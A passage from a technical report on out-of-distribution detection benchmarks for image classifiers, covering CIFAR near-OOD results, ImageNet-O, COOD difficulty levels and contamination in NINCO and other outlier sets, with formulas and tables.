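Fort and colleagues did not count the mislabelled images, but a few of them would barely affect the AUROC. At an AUROC of 96.23%, a CIFAR-10 outlier outscores 3.77% of ID images on average. If the fox, the kangaroo and the tractor each outscored every ID image, together they would add only 0.03 percentage points to that average. Accounting for all of it would take 377 such images. Label errors explain the highest-scoring outliers, but the known examples explain almost none of the gap between 96.2% and 100%.

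Fort and colleagues report an FPR95 of 18.7% for CIFAR-10 and 8.4% for SVHN. They treat outliers as the positive class, so these figures are the shares of CIFAR-100 images that the detector wrongly flags when it catches 95% of the outliers. This report defines FPR@95 differently, and converting between the two measures requires the full set of scores.

The published figures still give a minimum number of accepted outliers. At the threshold that rejects 95% of the CIFAR-10 outliers, the detector accepts only 81.3% of the ID images. Accepting 95% of the ID images requires a lower threshold, so the detector would accept at least as many outliers. FPR@95 is therefore at least 5%, or 500 CIFAR-10 images. The same reasoning gives at least 1,300 accepted street-number images. The printed examples are a small selection from the extreme end of these errors, and typical errors may look different.

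### The authors' own attempt at the task

Fort and colleagues also measured how well a person can separate the two CIFAR sets, using themselves as subjects. A program showed 20 images at a time, drawn with equal probability from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and the subject clicked on those that belonged to CIFAR-10's ten classes. Three sessions in April 2021 covered 3,780 images and gave AUROCs between 95.7% and 96.1%, with a weighted average of 95.9%. The results caption refers to a single author, so one person may have done all three sessions.

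The human test used CIFAR-10 as the ID set, because ten classes are easier to remember than a hundred. The network's AUROC with that ID set was 98.5%, which is higher than the human score. The human score is about the same as the network's 96.2%, but that figure is for CIFAR-100 as the ID set.

The two figures also come from different kinds of answer. The network gives each image a graded score, while the person only said yes or no, which leaves many ties. Wang and Xiao (2026), in *Attraction-Ranking Mismatch in Out-of-Distribution Detection*, write out the usual definition of AUROC, which counts a tie as half:

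$$\text{AUROC} = P(S_{\text{in}} > S_{\text{out}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P(S_{\text{in}} = S_{\text{out}})$$

Suppose a person says yes to a share $h$ of the ID images and to a share $f$ of the outliers. The ID image wins a pair outright with probability $h(1-f)$, and the two tie with probability $hf + (1-h)(1-f)$. Putting these into the definition gives

$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1 + h - f}{2} = \frac{h + (1-f)}{2}$$

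which is simply the average of the person's accuracy on ID images and on outliers. An AUROC of 95.9% therefore means an error rate of about 4.1%.

The network can also be scored on yes-or-no decisions, as the human was. With CIFAR-10 as the ID set, it wrongly flags 6.9% of ID images at the threshold that catches 95% of outliers. Scoring only yes-or-no decisions at that threshold would give an AUROC of (93.1 + 95) / 2, or 94.1%, which is below the human result. Another threshold might give a higher AUROC, so the comparison doesn't show whether the network or the human is better.

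The human test suggests that someone who knows these data sets well disagrees with the labels on about one image in 25. Some of those disagreements may be errors in the labels, since a person who correctly excludes a fox labelled "cat" is marked wrong. Fort and colleagues do not claim to have found the best possible human performance. They also do not report which images the person got wrong, so we can't tell whether people and networks fail on the same images.

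### Whether overlapping classes limit every model

Beneath the vehicle and animal pairs, Fort and colleagues write that the overlap between classes "limits the OOD performance of any model". Another experiment in the same paper puts a bound on that limit. In few-shot outlier exposure, the detector sees a few labelled outliers before the test. They took the embeddings of the fine-tuned network and trained a linear classifier on them with 110 outputs, one for each CIFAR-100 class and one for each CIFAR-10 class. The CIFAR-10 examples came from its training set, and they repeated them often enough to balance the classes. The score is the total probability of the 100 known classes:

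$$S(x) = \sum_{k=1}^{100} p(k \mid x)$$

The table gives the AUROC with CIFAR-100 as the ID set and CIFAR-10 as the outliers. The first row uses the Mahalanobis score and no labelled outliers.

| Labelled outliers per class | Network fine-tuned on CIFAR-100 | Network without fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96.2% | not reported |
| 1 | 98.7% | 88.7% |
| 10 | 99.5% | 95.7% |
| 100 | 99.7% | 97.7% |

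Ten outlier images, one per class, closed about two thirds of the remaining gap to 100%. The fine-tuned embeddings must already have separated most of the outliers from the known classes in a way that the Mahalanobis score did not capture. Fort and colleagues found that the outliers' labels mattered little on this network, since merging all ten classes into a single "outlier" class worked nearly as well.

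Even the names of the outlier classes can improve detection. CLIP, a model that places images and text in one space, classifies an image by comparing it with a list of class names. Without fine-tuning, its AUROC rose from 69.5% to 94.7% when Fort and colleagues added the ten CIFAR-10 names to the list of CIFAR-100 names.

Any limit that class overlap puts on AUROC must therefore be very close to 100%. The network may still be unable to tell a CIFAR-10 van from a CIFAR-100 van, because confusion that involves few ID images barely lowers AUROC. CIFAR-10 has 2,000 test images of automobiles and trucks, and CIFAR-100 has 300 of buses, streetcars and pickup trucks. Suppose a detector cannot distinguish these two groups at all and gives all 2,300 images low scores in random order, below every other ID image. A vehicle outlier then outscores half of the 300 on average, which is 1.5% of the 10,000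 ID images. If the other 8,000 outliers score below every ID image, an outlier outscores 0.2 × 1.5% = 0.3% of ID images on average, and the AUROC is 99.7%.

That invented detector matches the best result in the table while flagging buses as often as automobiles. Its FPR@95 would be 0%, because flagging all 300 ID vehicles rejects only 3% of ID images, and the metric allows 5%. It would be useless to an operator who needed to recognise buses. Fort and colleagues plotted the embeddings of buses, pickup trucks and automobiles in two dimensions, and their detector's boundary followed the classes more closely as they added labelled outliers. This suggests that some of the separation is real. The share of ID buses and pickup trucks that their detector flags would settle the question, but they report only the overall AUROC.

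The gain also depends on which outliers are used as examples. Denipitiyage, Karunanayake and colleagues (2025), in *RankOOD*, list results for the original form of outlier exposure, which trains the classifier to make low-confidence predictions on a large set of known outliers. With CIFAR-100 as the ID set, its AUROC was 99.9% on Tiny ImageNet but only 76.7% on CIFAR-10, below the 78.5% of plain MSP. They warn that the method favours outliers similar to those used in training. Their networks were much smaller than the transformer and had no large-scale pre-training, so this is not a direct test of the few-shot result. But it shows that a method can detect one near-OOD set almost perfectly without improving detection of another.

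### CIFAR results in 2025 and 2026

The 96.2% was a record in 2021, but CIFAR-10 is still a standard near-OOD set for CIFAR-100, as in *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026). Current results depend heavily on whether the network was first trained on a larger image collection. Every row below uses CIFAR-100 as the ID set and CIFAR-10 as the outliers.

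| Source | Network | Score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fort and colleagues, 2021 | Transformer pre-trained on ImageNet-21k, fine-tuned on CIFAR-100 | Mahalanobis | 96.2% |
| Denipitiyage and colleagues, 2025 | ResNet-18 trained only on CIFAR-100 | GEN, the best of 35 methods | 79.4% |
| Denipitiyage and colleagues, 2025 | ResNet-18 trained only on CIFAR-100 | Mahalanobis | 55.9% |
| Barkley and colleagues, 2026 | DINOv3-L, pre-trained, no fine-tuning | ReSCOPED | 94.3% |

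Papers that use the ResNet-18 networks often call them "pre-trained" too, but only in the sense that the classifier was trained on CIFAR-100 before the detector was added. GEN scores an image by how the softmax spreads its probability over the classes. The Mahalanobis score falls from 96.2% on the transformer to barely above chance on the ResNet-18. The formula is essentially the same, and both tests include mislabelled foxes and ambiguous vans, so most of the detector's misses on the ResNet-18 must come from that network's embeddings.

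*Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil, 2026) presents ReSCOPED, a detector that uses no CIFAR-100 labels. It computes embeddings of unlabelled CIFAR-100 images with DINOv3-L, a large pre-trained vision transformer whose weights are left unchanged. It then trains a small network to remove noise from these embeddings and uses that network to measure how typical a new embedding is. ReSCOPED scores 94.3%, within two points of the fine-tuned transformer of 2021. Without class labels, such a detector cannot learn that vans are labelled "bus" in CIFAR-100 but "automobile" in CIFAR-10.

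## ImageNet-O and COOD: test sets built from what models accept

The foxes and vans on the CIFAR lists came from test sets that nobody had filtered for difficulty. For ImageNet-1K, researchers have also built test sets from outliers that models accepted as known classes. Such a set contains many hard outliers in few images. The meaning of its results depends on which model's mistakes were used to build it and whether other models make the same ones.

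### ImageNet-O: outliers that fooled a ResNet-50

Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, built ImageNet-O from ImageNet-21k, the larger collection that contains ImageNet-1K. They removed the images of the thousand ImageNet-1K classes and ran a ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, on the rest. They kept the images that the network assigned to a known class with high confidence, measured by MSP, then picked 2,000 visually clear ones by hand. Graduate students memorised the known classes to recognise them during this work. ImageNet-O is therefore in effect a set of one network's high-confidence errors under one score.

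One ImageNet-O image shows the photosphere, the visible surface of the sun, and another shows verdigris, the green coating on weathered copper. No ImageNet-1K class covers either. Other outliers look much like a known class. For example, ImageNet-O has pictures of T-Rex, and triceratops is one of the 200 ImageNet-1K classes in its ID set. Earlier tests for ImageNet models used textures, scenery and synthetic blobs, which differ from ImageNet photographs in far more than their class.

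Hendrycks and colleagues looked for the causes of such errors in a companion set, ImageNet-A, which contains images of known classes that ResNet-50 misclassified. On these images, networks confused metal with sundials and thin radiating lines with harvestmen, and associated snow with shovels. Some of these associations may also explain misses on ImageNet-O, but the paper describes them only for ImageNet-A.

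### Whether other networks miss the same images

Hendrycks and colleagues tested other networks with the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR). Precision is the share of flagged images that are outliers, and recall is the share of outliers that the detector flags. A detector that flags at random has a precision equal to the share of outliers in the test. The test has 2,000 outliers and 10,000 images from known classes (50 from each of 200 classes), so chance is 2,000 / 12,000, or 16.7%.

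The ResNet-50 in this comparison was a new copy trained from scratch, and its AUPR was 16.2%. It doesn't share the chance errors of the copy used to select the images, so the images must be hard for this architecture and training set in general. AUPR was 15.2% for ResNet-18, a smaller relative, and 16.1% for DenseNet-121, a different convolutional design. Larger and newer networks did somewhat better, up to 24.8% for DeiT-base, a vision transformer. Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that the misses transfer reliably to networks that weren't used to select the images.

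This experiment lacks a control set of ImageNet-21k outliers that ResNet-50 did not classify with high confidence. The same networks might also do badly on those, since they come from the same source and show similar things, so it is hard to tell how much of the low AUPR comes from the filter.

Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023), in *A Framework for Benchmarking Class-Out-of-Distribution Detection and Its Application to ImageNet*, tested 525 publicly available ImageNet-1K classifiers on ImageNet-O and found much weaker transfer. Many classifiers did quite well, and ResNet-50 did worst. That conflicts with the earlier results, in which ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121 did worse than ResNet-50. One plausible reason is that Galil and colleagues used a publicly distributed ResNet-50, which may be the same network that filtered the images, while Hendrycks and colleagues tested a retrained one. The two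 papers also used different metrics, AUROC and AUPR.

Both results are consistent with ImageNet-O containing some outliers that are hard for many networks and others that fool only the network used to select them. The latter reflect selection bias, since a model looks worst on examples chosen because it got them wrong.

### How COOD sorts outlier classes by difficulty

Galil and colleagues responded to this bias by building a test for each model from the outliers it fails to detect. Their framework, COOD (for class-out-of-distribution), also starts from ImageNet-21k but works with whole classes instead of single images. They removed the thousand known classes and any broader or narrower category, such as "bear", which includes the known class "brown bear". They also removed duplicates and objects that usually appear together with a known one, as pool balls and pool tables do. For a given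 model and score $S$, the procedure is then as follows.

1. Draw 200 images from each outlier class, and set aside 150 for ranking and 50 for testing. Classes with fewer than 200 images drop out.
2. Average the model's score over the 150 ranking images $E_y$ of each class $y$. The result is the severity of the class for this model:

$$s(y) = \frac{1}{150}\sum_{x \in E_y} S(x)$$

3. Sort the classes by severity, from lowest to highest.
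4. Slide a window of 1,000 classes along the sorted list. Each position of the window gives one possible group.
5. Take the groups at the 0th, 10th, 20th and so on up to the 100th percentile of positions. These are difficulty levels 0 to 10.
6. Compute the AUROC at each level, with the 50 test images per class as outliers and the ImageNet-1K validation images as ID.

Suppose 6,000 outlier classes remain after the removals. The 1,000-class window then has 5,001 possible positions, and the eleven levels start 500 classes apart. Level 0 holds the 1,000 classes with the lowest model confidence, level 10 holds the 1,000 with the highest, and neighbouring levels share half their classes.

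Ranking and testing use separate images, so a class that reached level 10 because its 150 ranking images happened to be confusing is tested on a new sample. This removes luck in the choice of images, but luck in training still affects the results because the same trained network is used for both ranking and testing.

### How detection falls with difficulty

With MSP as the score, AUROC fell from level to level for all 525 models and was close to chance at level 10. Some fall is inevitable because the procedure sorts classes by the same confidence that the test then uses, so the size of the fall is more informative. Even for ViT-L/32-384, a large vision transformer that did best at every level, there were a thousand classes that MSP barely separated from the known ones.

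Contamination probably contributes to this. Bitterwolf and colleagues inspected a random sample of the COOD images and found known-class objects in 38.2% of them. Yang and colleagues add that many images of its outlier class "basin" are indistinguishable from the known class "lakeside". Images like these should collect at the top levels, because a good classifier is confident about them. If contaminated images score like ordinary ID images, a random ID image outscores them half the time. With a contaminated share $c$ and an AUROC of $A$ on the true outliers, the measured value is

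$$\text{AUROC} = 0.5\,c + (1-c)\,A$$

A detector with an AUROC of 90% on true outliers would score 75% at 38.2% contamination and 58% at 80%. The 38.2% figure is for the whole set, so contamination at level 10 is unknown.

The rankings also changed with the level, which a single average would hide. Knowledge distillation, which trains a network to imitate the outputs of another, was the most helpful training method at most levels above 3. Pre-training on ImageNet-21k helped more at levels 0 to 3, though networks trained that way have already seen the outlier classes. The best version of CLIP, given only the names of the known classes, beat 96% of the other models on average over all levels but fell below the median at level 10. Galil and colleagues suspect that the names caused the drop, since a picture of any butterfly partly matches the text "monarch butterfly".

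A classifier's accuracy on the known classes was a fairly good predictor of its outlier detection, with rank correlations between 0.60 and 0.73 at levels 0 to 8. Among the most accurate fifth of models, the correlation fell to between 0.34 and 0.43, so accuracy is a weaker guide when choosing among accurate classifiers.

Changing the score also had uneven effects. ODIN rescales the logits and slightly alters the image before computing the softmax. On ViT-L/32-384, it raised AUROC by 0.4% at level 0 and 9% at level 10, but it made some other models worse.

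Galil and colleagues conclude that a few levels are usually enough to choose a model, because the levels rank models similarly. This holds in the middle of the range, where neighbouring levels have rank correlations above 0.98. But the ranking at level 10 has a correlation of only 0.58 with the ranking at level 5 and 0.38 with the ranking at level 0, so an operator who expects very hard outliers would need to test on them.

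### Whether difficulty belongs to the class or to the model

The hardest outlier classes differ between models, which is a reason to make a separate test for each model. Galil and colleagues found that most outlier classes appear at every difficulty level for at least one of the 525 models, and they describe hardness as usually "subjective".

"At least one model" is a weak condition when there are 525 of them. If a class had only a 1% chance of being placed at a given level for any one model, independently of the others, the chance of it being placed there for at least one would be $1 - 0.99^{525}$, or 99.5%. A class could be hard for nearly all models and still meet the condition. The average overlap between two models' level-10 groups would measure transfer more directly.

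At least one class is hard for nearly every model. The viceroy is a butterfly that looks almost exactly like the monarch, an ImageNet-1K class, except for a black line across its hindwing. All the models labelled more than half of the viceroy images "monarch", and the class reached level 10 for most or all models. Galil and colleagues keep the viceroy in the test by default because it is a different species. Many applications wouldn't need that distinction, and the code lets users remove such pairs.

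### ImageNet-O on the networks of 2026

ImageNet-O is still in use, and *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) describes it as a valuable benchmark. Rozumnyi and colleagues tested eight networks on it and on two sets whose images people had checked for known-class objects, NINCO and ImageNet-OOD. Yang and colleagues drew ImageNet-OOD from ImageNet-21k. The table gives the FPR@95 of the best of 21 detectors for each network and set, with the gap in percentage points.

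| Network | ImageNet-O | NINCO | Gap between ImageNet-O and NINCO | ImageNet-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 69.2% | 59.4% | 9.8 | 64.1% |
| SwinV2-B | 38.4% | 32.0% | 6.4 | 36.5% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 32.8% | 26.3% | 6.5 | 35.5% |
| ViT-B/16 | 31.9% | 24.2% | 7.7 | 33.5% |
| DINOv2-g | 30.6% | 29.3% | 1.3 | 40.7% |
| DINOv3-7B | 30.6% | 18.1% | 12.5 | 38.4% |
| ConvNeXtV2-L | 22.7% | 17.0% | 5.7 | 25.7% |
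| EVA02-L | 18.0% | 16.9% | 1.1 | 18.8% |

The gaps suggest that ImageNet-O is hard for other networks as well as ResNet-50s. DINOv3-7B has the largest gap, and four other networks have gaps of 5.7 to 7.7 points. If ImageNet-O were hard only for ResNet-50s, these networks should have almost no gap, like EVA02-L (1.1 points). ResNet50's own gap is large, at 9.8 points, but unremarkable as a ratio. It accepts 16% more outliers on ImageNet-O than on NINCO, while DINOv3-7B accepts 69% more.

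Contamination may account for much of this. Bitterwolf and colleagues checked 400 random ImageNet-O images and found known-class objects in 20.2% of those they could judge. The set's outlier classes include "pickle", although "cucumber" is a known class, and Yang and colleagues point out "pastry dough", which falls under the known class "dough". The ResNet-50 filter could even favour such images, since a network that confidently labels a pickle "cucumber" has met the condition for keeping it. If a detector accepts a share $a$ of the contaminated images and a share $f$ of the true outliers, then

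$$\text{FPR@95} = c\,a + (1-c)\,f$$

If ResNet50's detector accepted every contaminated image, making $a$ 100%, its rate on the true outliers would be (69.2 − 20.2) / 0.798, or 61.4%, still above its 59.4% on NINCO. Contamination alone therefore can't quite close ResNet50's gap, though the remaining 2 points are within the uncertainty of the 20.2% estimate, which comes from about 390 images. Contamination could close the gap for any of the other seven. DINOv3-7B's gap would disappear if its detector accepted 80% of the contaminated images.

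EVA02-L was tested directly on the 309 images from the sample that contained no known class. Its FPR@95 was 12.3%, lower than its 16.9% on NINCO, so removing the contamination reverses the gap. The margin of error with 309 images is nearly 4 points, but the change is large enough to show that the published gaps can't be attributed to the filter.

Differences in model strength also complicate the comparison. ResNet50 is the smallest of the eight networks, the only one trained on ImageNet-1K alone, and by far the worst on NINCO. Five of the others trained with ImageNet-21k labels, so they probably saw ImageNet-O's images or classes beforehand. Hendrycks and colleagues advised anyone using the test against such training. When they pre-trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-21k, its AUPR on ImageNet-O rose from 16.2% to 21.9%. The ResNet50 of 2026 is also a separately trained version, and the best of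 21 detectors is seldom the MSP score that the filter used. Its 69.2% is therefore weak evidence of how biased the test is against the original network.

The ImageNet-OOD column shows results on outliers from the same source as ImageNet-O's, but not filtered by any network. ResNet50 does 5.1 points worse on ImageNet-O than on ImageNet-OOD and SwinV2-B does 1.9 points worse, but the other six do better on ImageNet-O. This pattern looks more like a bias against ResNet-50s than the one in the NINCO column does. The evidence is still indirect, because Yang and colleagues left all living things out of ImageNet-OOD, and ImageNet-O includes some contaminated images.

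### One list for all models or one for each

ImageNet-O tests every model on the same images, so two models' results are directly comparable. But those images were selected using a ResNet-50's errors, which gives an advantage to any model that makes different errors. COOD treats all models alike, but two models' results at level 10 are measured on different classes.

Galil and colleagues argue that the level-10 results can still be compared. If model A has an AUROC of 60% on its own hardest classes, it must get at least 60% on any other model's hardest classes. It therefore beats a model B that gets 55% on B's own hardest classes. The argument is valid, but it covers only B's hardest classes. B could still have an AUROC of 95% on A's.

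It also assumes that level 10 holds the classes with the model's lowest AUROC, which sorting by average confidence doesn't guarantee. Suppose 15% of ID images score below 0.70, 30% below 0.90 and 90% below 0.99. An outlier class whose images all score 0.90 has a mean ID percentile rank of 30%. Another class, with half its images at 0.70 and half at 0.99, has a lower average confidence, 0.845, but a mean rank of 52.5%. The second class is harder to detect, but COOD ranks it as easier. Sorting classes by mean rank would fix this, because AUROC is 100% minus the mean rank.

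An operator choosing between two models needs a common test, because both would receive the same inputs. After one is installed, its own level-10 classes are more useful, because they show what it is likely to accept by mistake. A common test can avoid favouring particular models if several networks each choose outliers from one hand-checked pool, and each network is scored only on outliers that the others chose. Scoring each network on its own list as well would show how far misses transfer between networks. If misses were fully shared, a network would do as badly on the other lists as on its own.

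## NINCO: outliers that turn out to contain a known class

The contamination rates given above for ImageNet-O and COOD come from a wider survey by Bitterwolf and colleagues, who inspected the outlier sets commonly used with ImageNet-1K and measured how much contamination distorts the results. They then built a replacement, NINCO (No ImageNet Class Objects), from images they had checked one by one.

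The NINCO paper distinguishes two kinds of contamination. In categorical contamination, the outlier class overlaps with a known class. For example, Places, a set of scenery photographs, has a class "hayfield", and ImageNet-1K has a class "hay". In incidental contamination, the classes don't overlap, but some of the outlier images also show a known object, such as an aeroplane in a picture of the sky or a plate in a picture of a table knife.

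Comparing class names can remove only categorical contamination. An earlier team removed four of the 47 patterns in Textures, a set of photographs sorted by pattern, because they matched known classes, as "cobwebbed" matches "spider web". This lowered the contamination rate only from 25.6% to 20.0%, partly because images of the pattern "striped" often show zebras, another known class.

Filtering outliers by class name can also miss an overlap. ImageNet's classes come from WordNet, a dictionary that arranges concepts in a tree, so a filter can discard every category above or below a known class. "Police dog" passes this filter because it is not above or below any breed in the tree, yet most of its images show German shepherds, a known class.

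### Contamination in eleven outlier sets

For the survey, Bitterwolf and colleagues drew 400 random images from each set and looked for objects from any of the thousand known classes. They did not count unclear images, which made up at most 6.7% of any sample.

| Outlier set | Where the images come from | Share with a known-class object |
|---|---|---|
| Places | Scenery in 50 categories | 59.5% |
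| Species | Animals, plants and fungi from iNaturalist | 57.0% |
| SSB-easy | ImageNet-21k, by distance in WordNet | 53.4% |
| SSB-hard | ImageNet-21k, by distance in WordNet | 41.6% |
| COOD | ImageNet-21k, filtered by class | 38.2% |
| ImageNet-1K-OOD | ImageNet-21k, 1,000 random classes | 32.1% |
| 360OpenSet | Classes from an older ImageNet competition | 26.9% |
| Textures | Objects showing one of 47 patterns | 25.6% |
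| ImageNet-O | ImageNet-21k, filtered by a ResNet-50 | 20.2% |
| OpenImage-O | General photographs, sorted by people | 4.9% |
| iNaturalist Plants | 110 plant species | 2.5% |

With 400 images, a rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 5 points, so the order of the top three is uncertain. The difference in rates between OpenImage-O and the five sets drawn from ImageNet-21k is much too large to be chance. Human labellers had judged the OpenImage-O images to be outliers, while most of the ImageNet-21k sets relied on class labels. In Species, the largest group is fungi, which mostly coincides with the known class "mushroom".

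### How a correct acceptance becomes a miss

Suppose 40 of the 100 images labelled as outliers in a test set show an object from a known class. A strong detector recognises most of these objects and correctly accepts the images, while a weak detector misses many of the objects.

| | Strong detector | Weak detector |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted, of 40 images with a known object | 36 | 16 |
| Accepted, of 60 true outliers | 6 | 18 |
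| Recorded FPR@95 | 42% | 34% |
| FPR@95 on the true outliers | 10% | 30% |

The test ranks the weak detector first, although it accepts three times as many true outliers. In the contamination formula used for ImageNet-O, $c$ is the contaminated share of the set, and $a$ and $f$ are the detector's acceptance rates for contaminated images and true outliers. The recorded rate therefore exceeds the true one by

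$$c\,a + (1-c)\,f - f = c\,(a - f)$$

A better detector has a higher $a$ and a lower $f$, and both increase the penalty. Here the penalty is 0.4 × (90 − 10) = 32 points for the strong detector and 0.4 × (40 − 30) = 4 points for the weak one.

Bitterwolf and colleagues found this pattern in real detectors when they tested a Vision Transformer on four of the 400-image samples before and after removing the contaminated images. On Species, FPR@95 fell by 25.6 points with MSP and by 33.2 points with the Mahalanobis score, the better of the two on this network. On Places, it fell by 19.6 and 26.3 points, respectively. For one strong detector, more than 85% of the Species images recorded as misses contained a known object.

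A detector can also get credit for a wrong prediction. One photograph shows a flying fox, a large bat that belongs to no known class, with oranges in the background. The Vision Transformer recognised the oranges, and the test counted this as a miss, as it did for the pole in the desert. A ResNet-50 wrongly labelled the image "squirrel monkey", but its confidence was so low that the test counted the result as a correct rejection.

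### What cleaning the sets changes for a 2026 detector

Bitterwolf and colleagues released the 2,715 images that passed their inspection. In 2026, Rozumnyi and colleagues used them to retest EVA02-L, the most accurate of their eight classifiers. For each full set and each cleaned sample, they reported the lowest FPR@95 among 21 detectors. The mean of these lowest values over the eleven sets fell from 22.6% on the full sets to 12.2% on the cleaned samples.

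The table shows the six most contaminated sets. The last column gives an estimate of how many contaminated images the detector accepted, calculated by applying the contamination formula in reverse. The estimate is rough because the best detector often differs between the full and the cleaned set.

| Outlier set | FPR@95, full set | FPR@95, cleaned | Images in cleaned set | Estimated acceptance of contaminated images |
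|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places | 25.3% | 9.2% | 153 | 36% |
| Species | 40.2% | 15.1% | 172 | 59% |
| SSB-easy | 30.0% | 7.3% | 151 | 50% |
| SSB-hard | 33.1% | 24.0% | 208 | 46% |
| COOD | 13.8% | 9.0% | 212 | 22% |
| ImageNet-1K-OOD | 48.2% | 35.7% | 235 | 75% |

The detectors accept 95% of ordinary ID images but a much smaller share of the supposed outliers that contain a known class. Many of the known objects in those images are probably small, partly hidden or in the background. A future network that recognised all of them would do worse on the uncleaned sets. On Places, a detector that accepted every image with a known object and rejected every true outlier would have an FPR@95 of 59.5%, more than twice EVA02-L's 25.3%. Picking the detector with the lowest FPR@95 on a contaminated set therefore partly rewards overlooking known objects. The best detector changed after cleaning on seven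 of the eleven sets.

The cleaned samples are small, with 151 to 383 images each. For Species, the margin of error is about 5 points on either side of 15.1%, far less than the drop of 25.1 points. Choosing the best of 21 detectors for each set also makes the cleaned results look too good, since a detector may win by luck on so few images, but this effect seems small. When Rozumnyi and colleagues combined all 2,715 images and used one detector throughout, it accepted 12.2%, compared with an average of 11.2% for the eleven separate results, weighted by number of images.

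The cleaning may also have removed some difficult true outliers. At a contamination rate of 26.9%, with at most 6.7% of images unclear, at least 272 images from the 360OpenSet sample should have remained, but the cleaned set has 236. Some of the missing images may have been ambiguous and also hard for a detector. Part of the improvement on the cleaned sets could therefore come from easier images rather than from the removal of known objects.

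Some sets remain hard after cleaning. EVA02-L still accepts over a third of the cleaned ImageNet-1K-OOD images and nearly a quarter of the cleaned SSB-hard images.

Unlabelled objects cause a similar problem in object detection. The failure analysis in the SAM3-O2D2 work found objects from known classes that had no label. If a detector correctly accepts such an object as known, an evaluation based on the labels counts this as an error.

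### Visual similarity is a different measurement

De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2026), in *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus*, also checked four traditional outlier sets for ImageNet, using CLIP's image embeddings. They split the ImageNet validation images into a gallery and a query set, each with 25,000 images, 25 per class. They measured how similar each query image was to its closest match in the gallery and set a threshold that 95% of the query images passed. When they compared 5,000 images from each outlier set with the same gallery, between 93.7% and 99.3% of the supposed outliers passed.

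The test shows only that the outliers look much like some ImageNet photograph, perhaps because of a similar background or composition. De la Jara and colleagues caution that the result is not a contamination rate. It also doesn't estimate how many images the data sets share, or imply that a detector can't tell them apart.

At least 93.7% of the iNaturalist plants passed the similarity test, but only 2.5% of the sample that Bitterwolf and colleagues inspected contained a known object. EVA02-L's best detector accepts only 1.2% of these plants. Similarity to the nearest gallery image is itself a detection score, and the share of outliers that passed is its FPR@95, so the high pass rate partly reflects how weak that score is.

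The same investigation did find one definite error. A photograph in the "igloo" category of Places is also in the ImageNet validation set, with small differences from image compression. A detector will give the two copies nearly the same score, so it is very unlikely to classify both correctly.

Because of these findings, De la Jara and colleagues used OpenOOD v1.5, which they describe as avoiding the known problems. This benchmark, by Zhang and colleagues, reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because it includes not only NINCO but also SSB-hard and Textures, which the survey found to have contamination rates of 41.6% and 25.6%.

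### Choosing and checking the NINCO images

NINCO contains 5,879 images in 64 outlier classes. Just over half of the classes come from Species, and the rest include dishes, household objects, scenery, and nursing-home equipment. Bitterwolf and colleagues chose varied and difficult classes, so a detector's average result does not estimate how often it would fail on a random unknown object.

They first checked whether each class could count as an outlier. An ImageNet class can have several names, and they excluded any candidate that matched even one of them. For example, the class "orangutan" also has the scientific name of the Bornean species. A Sumatran orangutan does not match the scientific name, but it is still an orangutan, so they would exclude it. They did consider the northern elephant seal distinct from the known class "sea lion", partly because sea lions have visible ears and elephant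 seals do not.

They then inspected every image themselves instead of hiring labellers. They removed an image if any part of a known object was visible, if they were unsure, or if the outlier itself was missing, as in photographs of animal tracks. Because a thousand classes are hard to remember, the screen showed a Vision Transformer's five most likely classes beside each image. This could introduce a small bias, because a person is more likely to overlook an object that the network also failed to list. Any known objects left in NINCO would then mainly lower the scores of networks that recognise objects this one does not.

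Bitterwolf and colleagues argue that software can't replace this work, because a program that reliably separated difficult outliers from known objects would already have solved the problem the test is meant to measure.

### The classes that detectors miss most

Bitterwolf and colleagues published the miss rates for every NINCO class with eleven scores on two networks, a Vision Transformer and the convolutional network ConvNeXt-B, both pre-trained on ImageNet-21k. The Vision Transformer with the Mahalanobis score had the lowest average FPR@95 in the study, 27.5%, but still missed most images in some classes. The table lists five such classes and the known class that the networks most often confused each one with.

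| Outlier class | Confused with | ViT, MSP | ViT, Mahalanobis | ConvNeXt, MSP | ConvNeXt, Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Galápagos fur seal | Sea lion | 100% | 98% | 99% | 100% |
| Cat-faced spider | Barn spider | 90% | 91% | 78% | 87% |
| Doughnuts | Bagel | 81% | 84% | 76% | 77% |
| Chicken quesadilla | Burrito | 86% | 73% | 85% | 83% |
| Spaghetti bolognese | Carbonara | 67% | 69% | 72% | 75% |

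The fur seal and the spider are hard for people too, but most people can tell a doughnut from a bagel. Even the fur seal photographs contain enough information to distinguish the animal from a sea lion. A Vision Transformer trained to classify ImageNet-21k, which has a "fur seal" class, labelled 92% of the seals correctly and called only 6% sea lions. But each of the eleven scores on the ImageNet-1K Vision Transformer missed at least 75% of the seals.

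Other misses depend on which score is used. The Vision Transformer accepted 32 of 33 microscope images of *M. wesenbergii*, a cyanobacterium, with MSP, but only one with the Mahalanobis score. On ConvNeXt, MSP accepted no gramophones and 81% of cupcakes, while the Mahalanobis score accepted 88% of gramophones and 11% of cupcakes.

These differences are almost invisible in the averages. On ConvNeXt, the mean FPR@95 over the 64 classes is 47.2% for MSP and 49.6% for the Mahalanobis score, even though the Mahalanobis score accepts most gramophones, shuttlecocks and fire extinguishers and MSP accepts few.

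An average can also improve without any progress on the hardest classes. MaxLogit, which uses the largest logit as the score, lowers the Vision Transformer's mean miss rate from 51.9% with MSP to 37.8%. Most of this gain comes from easier classes. The miss rate falls from 65% to 28% on pink-flowered rosybells, but rises from 90% to 96% on cat-faced spiders and from 68% to 88% on tree-kangaroos. On this network, the Mahalanobis score improves on MSP across both easy and hard classes, though not in every class.

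For these reasons, Bitterwolf and colleagues recommend publishing the result for each outlier class along with the distribution over all classes, which lets readers look up the classes that matter to them. Consistent gains over many classes are also better evidence for a new method than a lower mean miss rate, which may reflect tuning to a few test sets. But the class results are less precise than the mean. NINCO's classes have between 31 and 176 images, so the standard error of a miss rate can reach 9 percentage points in the smallest class.

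### What pre-training changes

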